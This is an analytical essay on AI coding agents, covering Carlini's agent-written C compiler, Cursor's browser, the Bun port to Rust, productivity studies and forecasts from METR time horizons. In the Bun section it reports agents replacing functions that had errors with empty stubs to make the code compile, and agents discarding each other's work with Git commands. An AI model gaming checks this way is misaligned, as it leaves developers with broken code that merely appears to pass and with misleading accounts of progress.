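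The finished compiler built a working Linux 6.9 for three families of processor, and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It still needed GCC to compile a small part of the x86 kernel that runs at startup, which has to fit within 32 kilobytes, because its own version took more than 60. Its assembler and linker, which handle the last stages of compilation, were buggy, so Carlini used GCC's in his demonstration. Even with every optimisation on, the compiler produced slower code than GCC does with every optimisation off.

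InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) describes a compiler that agents wrote with some human help. Carlini didn't write the compiler, but he put most of his effort into the tests and environment that guided the agents. Near the end, the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones, so he added automatic tests and stricter rules about what they could merge. He still couldn't remove several of the compiler's limitations, because new features and fixes kept breaking what already worked. SlopCodeBench found a similar decline on much smaller programs.

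Those limits apply to one model. Carlini had given the same project to the earlier Claude 4 models. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any large real program. Opus 4.6 was released only a few months later.

Anyone can download the compiler and try it. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed its code. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Lattner was generally impressed. Lattner concluded that agents automate implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important.

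### Cursor's browser

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) explains how Cursor organised its agents in layers. Planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. Cursor admitted that some agents ran for far too long and that the system needed regular fresh starts to prevent drift. It still concluded that hundreds of agents can make "real progress on ambitious projects". Fortune (2026) described the experiment similarly.

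Two days after Cursor published its account on 14 January, the blogger embedding-shapes posted a rebuttal, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026). The code failed to compile, with 34 errors, and the blogger couldn't find a version that compiled cleanly among the last 100 commits. Cursor had published a video and a link to the code, but no build instructions and no version that it said would work. The blogger concedes that Cursor never explicitly claimed to have a working browser.

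This was fair criticism of the evidence at the time, but the suggestion that the browser had never compiled was probably too strong. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), published on 23 January, Willison says he had tried the browser himself and taken screenshots. Some version therefore ran within days of the complaint, though that doesn't show how much human help the agents had in getting it to compile.

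The other dispute was about how much of the browser was new. AllMind's *Cursor's latest “browser experiment” implied success without evidence* reports that critics found heavy reuse of existing components. They named the browser engine Servo, the page-layout library Taffy, and a JavaScript parser copied into the project. A browser built on such components is not "from scratch" as most readers would understand it. The million lines may also include some of the copied code, so the line count is a poor measure of what the agents achieved.

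Even a single trillion tokens would be more than 450 times what Carlini's agents used, though Cursor's count may cover more than the browser. The work evidently went ahead without a rule that every change must compile, which is about the simplest check there is. The blogger's modest standard for claiming to have built a browser is that it compiles and displays a trivial page. Cursor could have gone further and reported what share of the public tests for web standards its browser passed, which would have been much more informative than a video.

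### The port of Bun

Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and its creator, Sumner, now works there. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. In Zig, programmers have to write code that releases memory the program no longer needs, and Bun kept leaking memory or crashing because its code released memory too early, twice or never. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

The agents inherited the architecture and algorithms, so this port isn't a new program in the sense used here. Sumner wanted the Rust code to look as if software had transcribed it from the 535,496 lines of Zig. The project's tests were in TypeScript, so they could run on either version. On one Linux system, they made nearly 1.4 million separate checks.

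Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then worked out when the program should release each piece of data, and he had them translate three of the 1,448 files as a trial. In the main run, one agent translated a file, two looked for faults and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled but would have released the same memory twice.

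About two minutes into the full run, several agents were using Git commands that disturbed or discarded each other's unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and later divided the agents among four copies of the project. When he told them to get everything to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stubs, so he changed the instructions again. No one knew the code better than Sumner, who monitored the work for most of the 11 days.

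None of the translated code worked at first. Agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then started on the failing tests. In two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the Rust version on 14 May, after the whole test suite had passed on all six platforms. He estimates three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to port it by hand. Nobody can check this estimate, and he says in practice the team would never have attempted it.

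By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig runs the code inside an `assert` in every build, while Rust removes a `debug_assert!` from the builds that users receive. One such line also added a file to a list, so the released version never added the file. Elsewhere, an agent left a placeholder value of 64 in a setting, which reduced the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects needed. The tests missed both faults.

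Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, makes a related objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He asks why the Zig version had so many bugs if its tests were good enough to use for approving a million lines that nobody had fully read. Kelley is hardly neutral, as his relationship with Bun had ended badly, but he is right that passing those tests doesn't make the program correct. His objection is weaker against the narrower claim that the port preserved Bun's behaviour, because a test suite can miss a rare memory fault that was always there and still detect most changes in what the program does.

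Faults in the original software can survive a rewrite. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) examined software libraries that agents had reimplemented. The agents had details of old security flaws and instructions to avoid them, but a single search by another agent still found several of those flaws per library on average.

Critics also alleged that the Bun team had altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass, according to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*. Sumner says the team didn't skip or delete any tests. Both claims could be true, since altering a test is different from skipping or deleting it. An alteration can also be legitimate. One test passed only if Bun gave an error when reading a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version needed less memory for each level and read the file successfully, so it failed the test.

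### Bun since the port

Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since 17 June. Willison checked the copy on his own computer and found the new version number and the names of 563 Rust source files in it. At the database company Prisma, Bun's database connections had stopped working after a server was paused. Sumner quotes a Prisma engineer as saying that the Rust version handled this fault and a memory leak perfectly. Prisma's product depends on Bun, so the company had a strong reason to test it properly.

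The stable release took much longer than the port. Sumner had announced it for 7 July, but Bun (2026) dates the release of version 1.4 to 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. That version also contained many new features, so the port can't account for the whole delay.

Shortly before the release, Piirainen, a user, complained about the state of the project in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. In one month, an automated account had made 15,800 commits and Sumner 790, and more than 5,000 pull requests were open. With this many changes, people can be reading little of the code closely, but the figures don't show whether the code is bad.

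The later *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026), from 10 October, fixes 166 issues and adds a type checker, which finds certain errors in TypeScript programs before they run. The checker is also a port of an existing program, so the team could again compare it with the original. It passes all 51,210 of TypeScript's own conformance tests. Sumner considered that insufficient, so the team deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects and compared each error with the original checker's output.

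Five months after the merge, the code is in wide use and still changing quickly. This is good evidence that a program can remain workable after agents have rewritten all of it. It is weaker evidence that the same holds for programs agents design, because Bun's structure came from people. In Carlini's compiler, where the agents made most of the design decisions, changes were causing trouble within two weeks. That project used an older model, though, so the trouble may not be due to who designed the program.

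### How far one success can be generalised

One working build that outsiders can examine is enough to show that a project was possible with that model, budget and supervision. Even if Carlini was lucky, his result shows that agents can write a compiler capable of building Linux, which a sceptic could reasonably have doubted before February 2026.

The same result can't show how often agents would succeed. Suppose 50 companies try to port a large program, ten succeed and only those ten write about it. Readers will see ten successes and no failures, although four in five attempts failed. Carlini's report is better than most in this respect because it describes how earlier models did on the same project, but it still covers only one task, which he chose himself.

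Carlini and Sumner work for the company that sells the model they used, and Cursor sells a product for running agents. These interests matter most for claims that outsiders can't check, such as how much a person had to intervene or how long the work would have taken by hand. They matter less for the claim that a compiler builds Linux, which anyone can test. The defects that Carlini and Sumner report are also fairly credible, since neither had an obvious reason to invent them.

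Before the agents started, the compiler and Bun projects had large test suites and an existing program that allowed precise checks of the result. The browser's builders either lacked such a check or didn't enforce one, and the quality of their result is the hardest to judge. Three projects are too few to prove that the check made the difference, particularly since the models and the people also differed. But the explanation fits the benchmark results, where agents did much better when they could see the tests.

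Experienced engineers drew the same conclusion from Bun's port to Rust. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely quotes Mitchell Hashimoto, who thinks Fable is at its best on difficult, focused tasks with "clear reward functions". Gergely adds that repeating the port requires an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code.

Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, thinks people underrate the Bun rewrite when they call it easy because the old version could serve as a reference. In his view, people who can build a verification system and give proper direction can get agents to produce highly complex software and refine it until it works. He may well be right, but building that system is a large part of the work of writing a new program. A team making something nobody has built before starts without the kind of tests that Bun's developers had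 accumulated over years of work on the Zig version.

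## Measurements of developers and firms at work

Nobody ported Bun by hand for comparison, so the time that agents saved on that port is only an estimate. An experiment can measure such savings by randomly assigning which tasks people do with AI tools and which they do without. Two well-known experiments of this kind gave opposite results, and the one in which AI saved time involved writing new code.

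### A toy web server and sixteen maintainers

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 test of GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as the programmer typed. The researchers asked 95 freelance programmers to write a toy web server in JavaScript and gave 45 of them Copilot. Everyone started with a skeleton of the project, a page of instructions and 12 tests they could see. The server only had to read a request as text and return the right response, without handling a network connection.

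Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took an average of 71 minutes, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes for those without it. The 95% confidence interval for this reduction, which allows for chance, is 21% to 89%. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran METR's first experiment on more realistic work. Sixteen developers brought 246 tasks from large open-source projects they regularly contributed to, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

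The developers didn't notice that AI had slowed them down. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. The freelancers in the Copilot experiment underestimated their gain, guessing 35%.

### How much of the contrast comes from new code

The experiments differed in much more than the age of the code:

| | Web server, 2022 | Mature projects, 2025 |
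|---|---|---|
| Code at the start | A skeleton | 1.1 million lines on average |
| Length of task | 161 minutes without AI | About two hours |
| People | Freelancers new to the code | Contributors with about five years on the project |
| AI tool | Early Copilot | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet |
| Standard for finished work | 12 visible tests | The project's own review |
| Time with AI | 56% less | 19% more |

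Neither task length nor better tools can explain the contrast. The tasks took about equally long, and the developers in the 2025 experiment had the better tools.

Expertise probably explains much of this. Less experienced programmers seemed to gain more from Copilot, although the evidence was borderline. Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Some developers praised AI's help with things they hadn't done before, such as writing a test for a web page. But they complained that it didn't know which odd-looking line was there to support old data, which is the kind of knowledge Naur thought a program's text could not convey.

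Results also depend on what counts as finished work. In METR's early trials on some of the same projects, agents working alone could often implement the core of a task but left out documentation or important tests, neither of which the web server task required.

The effects of new code and of expertise are hard to separate, because no developer has long experience with a program that doesn't exist yet. Becker and colleagues say their result is consistent with large gains on small new projects and in existing code that the developer doesn't know. If they are right about unfamiliar code, AI has less to offer mainly when the developer already knows where a change belongs, rather than when the code is old. An experiment could test this by giving newcomers the same tasks in the same mature projects.

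The 2025 experiment may also have missed some of the work AI helps with most. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, admits holding back "large open-ended greenfield stuff", meaning new projects, partly because these were harder to describe as a neat task.

### The tasks missing from METR's second experiment

This problem became much worse in METR's second experiment, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that with AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both results are consistent with no effect.

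METR writes the first result as "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as another slowdown. The literature review *Vibe Coding* (2026) apparently makes this mistake, since it says the estimate for the original group was essentially unchanged.

The new developers showed a smaller gain from AI, even though their projects included smaller and younger ones. This is at most weak evidence against a simple rule that AI helps more with new code, because the intervals overlap substantially and missing tasks could have produced the difference.

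Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks from the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so the total falls from 20 hours to 15, a 25% reduction. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining seven take 14 hours without AI and 12 with it, so the experiment would measure a reduction of only 14%.

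Some developers also refused to take part, and METR probably made this worse by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than it measured, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of the size. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tries to adjust for the missing tasks and developers and estimates a 20% speedup. Its author deliberately chose values that favour AI, so the estimate suggests that these gaps alone are unlikely to have hidden a doubling of speed in late 2025.

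People report much larger gains in surveys. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent claimed to be three times as fast with AI. The same people estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question.

Gains in speed and value can differ because people build things they would otherwise have skipped when code takes less work to write. An agent might reduce the work on `logsum` from a week to an afternoon, but if few people needed `logsum`, the time saved is worth little. This probably affects new programs more than patches, since a patch usually starts with a fault that somebody has noticed. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in 2025 had been.

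### Twice as many pull requests at one company

Company records show what happens when nobody has to give up AI for an experiment. The drawback is that developers choose when to start using it and how much.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is based on records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target for engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

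That increase includes the effect of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting it with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while these colleagues go from 20 to 24. The developer's output has grown by a factor of 1.5 and theirs by 1.2, so the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5/1.2, or 1.25.

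The main estimate from this kind of comparison is that using AI multiplied developers' output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as the developer used it more. The size of the gain is uncertain, partly because being productive may lead developers to use more AI. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who haven't yet adopted, give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. Those methods probably understate a gain that builds up over time.

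The gain was also larger in newer code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain could be due to chance. This is some of the best field evidence that AI helps more with newer software. But most pull requests in a three-year-old repository change existing code, so this isn't a comparison of new programs with patches. Programming language may also account for some of the difference, because the older repositories included a large core written in Ruby from 2012 onwards, while the newer services used languages such as TypeScript and Python.

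Developers' pull requests don't suggest a shift towards new work. At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers opened 2.6 times as many that fixed bugs and 2.1 times as many that added features. Both figures may be inflated, because the researchers sorted pull requests by title and similar clues, and AI tools write more uniform titles than people do. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or ones that AI had introduced.

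Developers could have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The cost appeared in review. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, and it made up much of the difference with automated review:

| Share of pull requests | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
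| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that undid earlier work didn't rise. This is only mildly reassuring, because somebody has to notice a problem before a team undoes a change, and people were examining less of the code. *Vibe Coding* reports less reassuring figures from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Among 22,000 developers, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than individual output. Faros's customers may differ from the company in the study, and the figures don't show that AI caused the bugs.

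The company paid for AI tools without limits and encouraged everyone to use them. He et al. therefore treat their estimate as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

### Where the gain goes between code and product

Merging a pull request doesn't put software in front of users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers from typing code to publishing releases, combining public records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tool.

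By 2026 it was hard to find developers who didn't use AI privately, so the researchers matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, then compared what the two did next. They also ran the same analysis on coding tools that don't use AI, to check that the method didn't show gains whenever a developer tried something new.

These are the cumulative effects of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own:

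| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute this gap to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing a change or deciding that a version is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which is low and means that more AI output can't easily make up for a shortage of human effort.

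As an illustration, let C be the amount of code and H the amount of human effort, both equal to 1 before AI, and give them equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.25, the output Y of one stage satisfies

Y⁻³ = ½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³.

If human effort stays the same, output rises by 21% when AI doubles the code and by only 26% when AI supplies unlimited code. The model has several such stages in a row, so the gain can shrink at each one.

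The elasticity is derived from the same shrinking gains it is meant to explain, so it describes the pattern but is weaker evidence of the cause. The line and release counts at the two ends of the table may also exaggerate the loss. Agents tend to write wordy code, which inflates the line count, and a team that publishes a version every month will make 12 releases a year even if each one contains twice as many improvements. Still, bad measures are unlikely to explain all of the fall from 17.3 to 1.3.

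The researchers also looked for new software in four marketplaces, which is closer to counting new programs. The number of new applications has risen sharply since mid-2025 in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less on Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new applications in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, didn't rise in any of the four. A growing share of new applications failed to attract even a modest number of users.

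One explanation is that many of the extra applications are poor. Another is that users need time to discover good ones. The data can't separate the two. The count also leaves out software that people write for themselves or their employers. A `logsum` that saves one team an hour a day would never appear in a marketplace, and agents may have added the most through programs like it.

### What a share of AI-written code measures

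Technology companies usually describe their progress by the share of their code that AI writes. Google has reported 75%, and Anthropic has reported over 80% of merged code. These figures don't measure how much work AI has replaced.

Suppose a programmer who used to write 100 lines a day by hand now writes 50 and merges another 200 from an agent. AI's share of the lines is 80%, although the programmer still types half as much as before and has 200 more lines to check. The total number of lines is 2.5 times what it was, but the value of the work may have grown much less. If the agent had used 400 lines to do the same job, AI's share would have been 89%, even though the result would have been worse.

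The share also leaves out the hours people spend deciding what to build, writing instructions and reviewing the results. It doesn't separate new programs from patches. Companies may also count differently, so Anthropic's higher figure doesn't show that it has automated more than Google has.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-created by the end of the study period, but their main estimate is that output rose by a factor of 1.46. If the label had meant that people did only a tenth of the work, output could have risen tenfold.

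An independent estimate shows a similar gap. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions and applied it to over 30 million commits. It attributed 29% of Python functions from the United States to AI. The summary published with the study's data, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), reports that this use of AI raised code contributions by 3.6%, so programmers would presumably have written most of those functions anyway.

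OpenAI said that over half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. This figure excludes failed tasks, so agents must have finished less than half of all such tasks without help. If they succeeded at 80% of them, for example, they finished fewer than 40% alone. An intervention might be a one-word answer or a complete change of plan, and these would have very different effects on how much of a person's time the agent saves.

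### What people ask coding agents to do

Logs of real sessions show how often people ask for new code at all. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. A language model sorted the developers' 229,000 prompts by purpose:

| Purpose | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Understanding existing code or behaviour | 18.2% |
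| Managing versions with Git | 12.6% |
| Creating new code | 12.1% |
| Debugging | 12.1% |
| Other | 31.5% |

Restructuring code, writing tests and setting up connections make up the rest. "Creating new code" includes features for existing programs, so requests for entirely new programs must make up less than 12.1%. But the number of prompts is a poor measure of the amount of work. One prompt, such as "Write a tool that reports errors per hour", might produce 500 lines, while the next ten each change one line. New programs could therefore account for a much larger share of the code than of the prompts.

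Agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code in 41% of sessions and none of it in 25%. The share of sessions in which agents wrote nearly all the code grew from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. People who share their sessions are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most developers, so these proportions may not apply to others.

Even this group supervises agents closely. In sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted the agent, corrected it or reported a failure after about half of their prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification only about 3% of the time. Of all the code the agents wrote, 59.4% ended up in a commit. The other 40% or so would not count in a company's figure for AI's share of merged code.

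Sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code also cost more, with a median of $2.71 per 100 committed lines, compared with $0.92 when the developer and the agent both wrote code. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in the sessions left mostly to the agent and 0.15 in the shared ones. Some of the security gap may come from differences between projects, since people may be more willing to hand over a prototype than a program others depend on. A cost gap remained after Baumann and colleagues adjusted for the type of request and the subject of the project.

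## Why forecasts of automated programming differ

By the time researchers publish measurements of developers at work, newer models have usually replaced the ones the developers used. Anyone planning a few years ahead therefore has to rely on forecasts, and current forecasts range from 2027 to the middle of the century. Some of this spread comes from disagreement about AI, but a good deal of it arises because forecasters are predicting different events.

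### Two forecasts that have come due

Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, wrote in the 1960s that programming as an occupation was much more likely to die out than to gain unlimited power. He added, "More and more, computers will program themselves." In *Learn the Language of Software*, Ng quotes these lines while arguing that people should still learn to code.

Simon gives no date in the passage, but he did elsewhere. In a 1960 essay, he expected machines to be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation in "much less than twenty-five years" (discussed in Langlois 2002, *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*). In 1965 he predicted that machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do" within 20 years (cited in Gorelik 2026, *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"*).

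People were still writing the software when both deadlines passed in 1985. By Gorelik's figures, the United States had about 700,000 computer programmers in 2000, who in the official statistics write code to somebody else's design, and about as many software developers, who also work out what to build. By 2019 there were 425,000 programmers and 1.71 million developers. Simon was wrong about the occupation as a whole but roughly right about the narrower job of programmer, although language models can't have caused that decline because it came before they could write useful programs.

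Gorelik argues that every new tool since the programming language COBOL, designed in 1959 and 1960, has automated some of the writing and left people to decide what to build. This is a reason to doubt confident predictions, but the earlier tools couldn't propose a design, so the pattern may not continue. Job counts also don't measure what machines can do. Simon wrote that if computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, companies will employ relatively fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though computers are better at both jobs. So we can't infer how many programmers will have work from a forecast that AI will write better code than people.

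Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a much more precise forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reports that he expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He said that in 12 months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...".

The 90% forecast was wrong. Even Anthropic reported that AI wrote just over 80% of its merged code in May 2026, eight months after the later deadline, and there is no sign that the rest of the world was ahead of it. The 12-month forecast is harder to call false because Amodei said "may", but AI was not writing essentially all code in March 2026. He got the direction right, and at his own company he may have been too early by only a year or so. Unlike Simon, he expected programmers to remain necessary, to specify what software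 should do.

### How METR fits a time horizon

Many current forecasts extrapolate METR's time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours may not itself work for two hours. The figure applies to METR's tasks, which are mostly software jobs with a definite end, so it doesn't mean the agent can do half of everything that people do in two hours.

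*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure:

1. People with the relevant skills do the tasks while METR times them.
2. The model attempts each task about eight times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

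If t is the human time for a task and h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success p satisfies

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b(log₂ h − log₂ t),

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a model whose odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, b is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the formula reduces to p = h/(h + t). These are the results for such a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours:

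| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 29% |

The example is close to a real case. In spring 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and the technology writer Ramez Naam puts its 80% horizon at four hours.

Whether a 50% chance of success is good enough depends on how the result is checked. If a test suite can recognise a correct program, the user can run the agent again when it fails. Without one, somebody has to review two days' worth of work that has an even chance of being wrong. A project that needs ten such tasks to go right would succeed about once in a thousand tries if nobody fixed the failures. The 80% horizon is a better guide to what an agent can do unattended, and software that people depend on usually has to be much more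 reliable than that.

### Doubling times and the 16-hour limit

METR originally found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. A chart by Dror Poleg, using METR's data up to April 2026, gives 129 days since 2023 and 188 days over the whole period. The estimated growth rate therefore depends heavily on the starting year. With a doubling time of seven months, the horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year, compared with 17-fold at 89 days.

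Some of the fast growth in AI time horizons may come from measuring tasks by how long they take people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take people two minutes turned out to be almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. A model can therefore go from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

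The best models crossed that easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so trends that include those years probably overstate the pace. But this can't fully explain the recent speed. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* reports a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models, even when only those from 2025 are counted, and most leading models of that year were already past 30 minutes.

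METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using in spring 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time, so estimating it requires tasks that the model often fails. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, so a model that solves nearly all of them provides very few failures from which to estimate a horizon. Version 1.1 of the task set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest. Under this version, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, with an upper bound 2.3 times as high.

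The analysis also matters more as models approach the limit. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons. Correcting it lowered those horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. But 20% is only about a third of a doubling, so an error of this size moves a forecast by only weeks.

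### One extrapolation at two speeds

Suppose that on 1 April 2026 the best model had a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of four hours. If a working month is 160 hours and a working year is 2,000, the 50% horizon has to double log₂(2,000/16) ≈ 7 times to reach a year. The following dates assume that the doubling time stays constant:

| Horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every seven months |
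|---|---|---|
| One month of work, 50% success | January 2027 | March 2028 |
| One month of work, 80% success | July 2027 | May 2029 |
| One year of work, 50% success | December 2027 | April 2030 |
| One year of work, 80% success | June 2028 | June 2031 |

Both doubling times come from METR's data, but they lead to forecasts 28 months apart for when AI will complete year-long tasks with 50% success. The forecasts for month-long tasks are only 14 months apart, because errors in the growth rate accumulate with every doubling and month-long tasks are fewer doublings away.

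The starting point can matter even more. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that in real work at OpenAI, models reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. If the 80% horizon is 16 minutes in October 2026, it must double nearly 13 times to reach a year. That would happen in November 2029 at the faster rate and in April 2034 at the slower one.

Careful extrapolation can still go wrong, sometimes by underestimating progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes its author's forecast, made early in 2026, that the 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year and would more likely than not be between 15 and 40. The best measured horizon was then about five hours. A month later, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, although Anthropic had released it only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5. The author doesn't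 take the exact figure literally, but the increase was more than half of the growth expected for the year.

### What the current forecasts predict

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treats an "automated coder", which could do all of an AI company's coding, as a milestone on the way to much faster AI research. Naam reports that in the group's original *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, AI could complete software tasks more than a year long by the end of 2027. The group has since revised its forecasts. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI aims to have, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can make progress on deep learning and alignment.

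Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, projects that if the trend continues, AI will be capable in 2027 of tasks that take a person weeks. In the same month, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of experts and experienced forecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away, citing abilities that agents still lacked, such as learning continually from experience.

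| Event | Date | Conditions | Author |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do tasks that take a person weeks | 2027 | The trend continues | Anthropic |
| AI can do software tasks that take a person over a year | End of 2027 | Fast-takeoff scenario from 2025, since revised | AI Futures Project |
| Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A company goal, not a neutral prediction | OpenAI |
| AGI | About a decade after the interview | None stated | Karpathy |
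| AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (forecasters' median), 2050 (experts' median) | It happens before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |

Most of these forecasts could be right at the same time. An AI system might run experiments for OpenAI in 2028 and still, in 2045, be a worse lawyer or manager than a good professional. The institute's panel also had to imagine AI succeeding in every such occupation, so its date depends on the occupation where AI takes longest to succeed. A company couldn't tell from either result whether an agent could write its next internal tool.

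The forecast in the last row assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median estimate of that chance was 80%. If half of that chance falls before 2050, the implied probability of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. The institute has separately warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress.

Anthropic's forecast requires much less progress. In the extrapolation above, the 50% horizon reaches two weeks of work, or 80 hours, by August 2027 even if it doubles only every seven months. However, a model would still fail half of the tasks of that length, so users might not call it "capable" of them. The *AI 2027* scenario requires the fast rate to continue, and people who expect this often think that AI will speed up its own development.

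### Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over

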